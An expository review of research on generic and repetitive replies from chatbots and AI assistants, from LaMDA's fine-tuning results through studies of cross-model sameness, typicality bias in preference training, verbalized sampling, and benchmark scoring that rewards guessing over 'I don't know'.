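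*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes the chatbot, which had many parts, some of them scripted. For conversations about daily life and feelings, it used a medium-sized GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same emotional conversations that Facebook used. The model generated 20 replies by nucleus sampling, and the chatbot usually chose one that contained a question.

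The model generally gave interesting and relevant replies to longer messages. When the user said only "okay", "nothing" or "i don't know", it tended to give a bland reply, and the conversation did not progress. The combination of pretraining, fine-tuning and sampling had therefore not eliminated bland replies. Paranjape and colleagues suspected that the cause was the fine-tuning data, in which people write much longer messages about their experiences.

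Another explanation is that a short message contains little information about what to say next, as with the uninformative emails in Google's Smart Reply. Both explanations could be true. The Stanford team did not report an experiment that would distinguish between them or a count of bland replies.

They responded by trying to get users to say more. They tested ten ways of introducing the question "how are you feeling?" and measured the length of the answers. Users gave the shortest answers when the chatbot asked without first mentioning anyone's feelings. They said more when it mentioned negative feelings than when it mentioned positive ones, and more still when it said it had negative feelings itself and added a short invented anecdote.

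In a follow-up study, *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) examined 100 randomly chosen exchanges from these conversations to find what went wrong. The user's message was unclear in 22 of them, often because of background noise or a speech-recognition error. The model tended to respond to an unclear message as if the user had said something more predictable, or to ask a vague question such as "What is it?"

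The chatbot made an error in 53 of the 100 replies, and in 46% of replies to users who had been clear and weren't already dissatisfied. Users complained or tried to leave immediately after only 8 of the 53 errors. They tolerated repetition least. See and Manning had no separate category for generic replies, so their figures can't show how common these were. Their program also chose the longest suitable sample, because long replies tended to have more substance. BlenderBot similarly set a minimum length.

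### Size or fine-tuning

Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, provides the clearest comparison between size and fine-tuning. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion weights on 1.56 trillion words of conversation and web text. They kept the two questions from Meena and added a third, because a reply can be sensible and specific but still useless. Their example is the advice to throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it.

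Workers marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Only replies already marked sensible and specific could qualify. Five workers rated each reply, and it counted as interesting only if at least three of them marked it so.

Thoppilan and colleagues collected these ratings for 6,400 conversations and trained LaMDA to predict them. The program then generates several replies, discards any that it predicts are unsafe, and chooses the one with the highest value of

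3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

They also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pretraining data, and trained the model further on those. A final stage taught it to look up facts. These are the scores on the 1,477 conversations from Meena's test:

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, pretraining only | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
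| 8 billion, pretraining only | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% |
| 137 billion, pretraining only | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% |
| 8 billion, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 77.4% | 22.2% |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Without fine-tuning, making the model almost 70 times larger raised specificity by only 3 points. Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score by 28 points, putting it well above the largest model without fine-tuning. The fact-finding stage contributed little to the improvement, since the largest model had already reached 77.1% before that stage.

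The specificity score also rises when more replies make sense, because a reply that makes no sense can't count as specific. Dividing the specificity score by the sensibleness score removes this effect. Among sensible replies, 61% were specific for the smallest pretrained model and 62% for the largest. After fine-tuning, these figures were 91% for the smallest and 86% for the largest. Larger fine-tuned models gave sensible replies more often, but greater size did almost nothing to make a sensible reply more specific.

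When people replied to the same conversations for Meena's test, 94% of their replies were sensible and 69% were specific, so about 73% of their sensible replies were specific. By this measure, the fine-tuned models were more specific than people, which one would not expect from imitating human conversation alone.

Another comparison suggests that size wasn't enough. The largest pretrained LaMDA had an SSA of 65% on these conversations, while Meena, with about a fiftieth of the weights, reached 74% using similar decoding. Only half of LaMDA's pretraining data was conversation, which may explain the difference. The two groups of raters may also have applied different standards.

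"Fine-tuning" here includes both further training on selected conversations, which changes the model's probabilities, and choosing replies by their predicted ratings, which is a form of decoding. Thoppilan and colleagues didn't report separate scores for the two. If most of the gain came from choosing better replies, even the small pretrained model must often have produced a specific reply among its samples.

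How much the data filters helped is harder to judge, because the DialoGPT and Meena papers report no versions trained without them. BlenderBot's filter removed comments of fewer than five characters but not common ones, so "I don't know" remained in its training data, and the version with no minimum reply length did worst in comparisons with people. But BlenderBot also used beam search, so its results can't show whether a model of Meena's size, using Meena's sampling method, would still have given generic replies if stock replies had been left in its training data.

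## Sameness in the replies of AI assistants, 2022 to 2026

LaMDA's developers used people's ratings to choose among replies and select training examples. Later assistants, the best known being ChatGPT (2022), depend on ratings much more. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers by maximum likelihood. Then, in preference training, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more probable.

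An assistant can give full answers that are still nearly all the same. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models 50 times each to write a metaphor about time. All but one of the 750 answers contained a metaphor, and four-fifths compared time to a river. Meena's raters would probably have marked such an answer as specific, and mutual-information scoring would favour it because the request is easy to infer from it. Readers can see the sameness only by comparing several answers.

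A request for a metaphor is easier to answer fully than vague small talk, so this doesn't show how often assistants give empty replies in ordinary conversation.

### The same answer from different models

A year earlier, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had measured this sameness on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and chose 100 after checking by hand that each allowed many good answers. More than 70 models answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, using nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. The team measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their embedding vectors.

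When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models were only a little less alike, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

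Schaeffer and colleagues disputed three parts of this study, starting with its main example, the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and seen two groups, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to, both for their own 15 models and for 43 of the original models, whose answers Jiang and colleagues had shared. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares for each metaphor can add up to more than 100%.

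| Comparison | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Next most common | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The replies about time had one dominant idea and many rare ones. This corrects the earlier description but makes the example look more repetitive. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it does not represent the others well.

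Their second objection concerned the baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and usually a length, so they will be far more alike than answers to unrelated requests, even if their ideas differ. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, and that 20% or 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but pairs overall still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

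Answers from people would be a better baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The third dispute was about remedies. The 61% came from min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, and Jiang and colleagues argued from this result that developers should preserve variety during training, so that users don't have to find the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods, especially since nobody had shown that min-p increases variety. The original study also had not tested a change in training.

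They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings spread the answers more widely in the embedding space. With the strongest ones, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But that model could classify fewer answers, the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

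### A comparison with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with human ones. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had about three human answers, and each of 23 open-weight models answered every prompt 50 times.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
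|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison, between different models and different people, shows a gap of about 0.09. Davey and colleagues also defended comparing one model with several people, because many users consult the same assistant but hear from many different people.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the embeddings, so Davey and colleagues also measured how many four-character sequences two answers shared. One model's answers had an overlap of 0.275, compared with 0.133 for people's, and cutting every answer to its first 500 characters hardly changed either figure. Length and the embedding program are therefore unlikely to have caused the difference. The human baseline is still limited, and the study didn't include the closed models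 that most people use.

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. In general, the better a model could translate into a language, the more alike its answers were compared with people's. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages they handled badly, and incoherent text scores as varied on these measures. But the pattern remained when the researchers excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language.

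### How ratings can narrow the answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggested that the raters are partly responsible. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will reward the most conventional of several equally good answers. Write x for the request, y for an answer, and π₀(y | x) for the probability that the model gave the answer before preference training. Zhang and colleagues described the reward as

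r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text, which they called typicality bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful in 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that were rated equally correct. Raters did, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities. This supports the hypothesis, but equally correct answers can still differ in usefulness. A clearer or more complete answer may also be more probable, in which case raters would be rewarding quality rather than familiarity.

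Reinforcement learning normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the original. The best possible model under this objective has

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

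The old example with "I don't know" shows how strong this can be. Suppose that a model compares time to a river in 5% of its metaphors and to each of 47 other things in 2%, that all 48 comparisons are equally good, and that α is 0.5. Leaving out the rarest comparisons, the formula gives:

| Penalty β | Exponent γ | Share of rivers | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1 | 5% | 2% |
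| 0.25 | 3 | 25% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 84% | 70% |

These values only illustrate the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula, because they estimated it from the average log-probability per word or part of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Reward models may add to the sameness. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores followed the ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will make that answer more likely.

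### When the variety disappears

Researchers can test Tülu 3, a family of open models, after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems, and measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity. The original model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced this to 20.8%, and preference training then roughly halved it to 10.8%. Fine-tuning therefore caused the larger loss, but some of that loss may be harmless, because a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions also wanders off the subject, which raises its score.

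Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) review several of them in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of summaries but had no meaningful effect on the variety of answers to instructions. In another, some families of models lost most of their variety in fine-tuning and others in preference training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues blame the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. They found that these markers restrict what a model writes, even at high temperatures.

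Skobelev and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning must reduce variety. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. Write C(p) for this chance among people and C(q) for the chance in the model. They proved that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The divergence on the right is how much the model's average loss in maximum-likelihood training exceeds the lowest possible loss. A model close to that minimum can't be much more repetitive than the people it imitates, provided the program samples its answers.

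The experiments supported this. Three of four small assistants gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough fine-tuning on real survey answers, all four gave matching answers about as often as people did. On programming problems, some models' answers were at first more varied than people's and others' were less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

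This argument is similar to the one in 2015, but researchers now suspect the ratings, as well as the training conversations, of making replies alike. Vinyals and Le complained that likelihood ignores what people want from a conversation. Preference training takes this into account, but it loses the guarantee that a well-trained model is as varied as its data.

The biggest change is that sampling may no longer cure sameness. Early chatbots gave generic replies when a program searched for the most probable reply, and sampling was a cure. Raising every answer's probability to the power γ has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ, so when γ is very large, the model always gives what used to be its most probable answer. If preference training has built this tendency into the weights, ordinary sampling will reproduce it.

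### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the request. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The idea is that a model tends to give the most typical answer, which is the most typical joke when the request is for one joke but a varied set when the request is for a distribution.

Thirty people per task rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

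| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, while the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. For example, when GPT-4o produced up to 1,000 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, it covered 94.1% of the correct answers with the simpler request and 92.2% with verbalized sampling.

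A model that repeats itself when asked for one answer can still produce others. After preference training, Tülu scored about 30% with verbalized sampling and 10.8% without it. Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep rare but good answers when selecting preference data, train on several valid answers to a request, or reward novelty and surprise.

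### Several replies to one message

In conversation, a program that writes several possible replies also has to pick one. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, split the work into writing five replies and choosing one, much as mutual-information reranking had done. They tested small models on DailyDialog and on conversations about emotional experiences.

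Of the methods tested, the one that worked best for most models was to have the model write its five replies one after another. Each new request included the earlier replies and an instruction to write something different in both meaning and wording. Five people counted how many of the five replies had different meanings. With Llama 2's 7-billion-weight model, the average was 4.58, compared with 2.33 when the model answered the same request five times independently. The number of coherent replies was about the same, at 4.85 and 4.73. The independent replies were generated at a temperature of 0.7, which made repetition more likely.

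Lee and colleagues trained a preference model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then used it to choose one reply from each set of five. Other people preferred the chosen reply to the same Llama model's ordinary reply in 74% of cases, and preferred the ordinary reply in 8%. They preferred the chosen reply to a random one from the same set in 58% of cases, and the random one in 17%, so both the variety and the selection helped.

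Choosing by preference also made the replies more varied. On DailyDialog, distinct-2 was 0.61 for ordinary replies, 0.77 for random choices from the sets and 0.83 for the preferred ones. Typicality bias should have made the preferred replies less varied. Perhaps people choosing a conversation partner care more about whether a reply is interesting than people rating the helpfulness of an answer do, but the experiment had too few annotators to settle this.

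Zhang and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling in conversation. Models played people being urged to donate to a children's charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the program picked one at random, in some versions weighted by the probabilities the model had given. The simulated donations and the variety of words both came closer to those of real participants, though the models still wrote more complicated sentences than people did.

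### Repeated moves in a conversation

Two replies can use different words and still do the same thing. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, studied this kind of repetition in conversations with people who wanted emotional support. They divided supportive replies into ten kinds of move, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice, and trained a classifier to find them. They calculated how often a move in one reply appeared again in the next.

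The figure was 27% for people and 50% to 56% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all old models by 2026. People and models scored almost the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

Part of the gap comes from the length of the replies. In a later test, a small Qwen model used an average of 4.5 of the ten moves per reply, while people used two. If both chose their moves at random, a given move would recur 45% of the time for the model and 20% for people. But Zhan and colleagues found that a model was much more likely to use a move if its last reply had contained it, which made little difference for people.

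They then trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the quality of the support plus a reward for novelty:

reward = quality + KL(Q ‖ P)

Q is the mix of moves in the new reply, and P is the mix in the previous one. The program put both rewards on the same scale before adding them. These are the results for the 4-billion-weight model, with a language model scoring empathy from 1 to 5:

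| Training | Words per reply | Empathy | Moves repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 3.75 | 57% |
| Quality reward only | 205 | 4.62 | 67% |
| Quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 42% |

The quality reward came from a model trained on preferences between counselling replies, so preference training made this chatbot more repetitive. Its longer replies explain some of the increase. Adding novelty reduced the repetition without lowering the empathy score. The chatbot always continued a fixed human conversation, so it never had to follow its own earlier replies.

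### When "I don't know" is the right answer

In 2015, Li and colleagues treated "My name is Robert" as a better reply than "I don't know", although the chatbot had no name. Such inventions did little harm in casual conversation. People now ask assistants for facts, and a specific but invented answer can mislead them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

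Some errors of this kind begin in pretraining. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can only memorise it. Kalai and colleagues showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. It could avoid these errors by answering every question with "I don't know", but it would then be a very bad model of its training text.

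Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. Developers who choose the model with the best scores will therefore favour one that guesses.

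Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

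This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model on the new scoring to see whether it guessed less. The model would also need a good estimate of its chance of being right. A very high threshold would reward "I don't know" even when the model had an answer that was probably correct.
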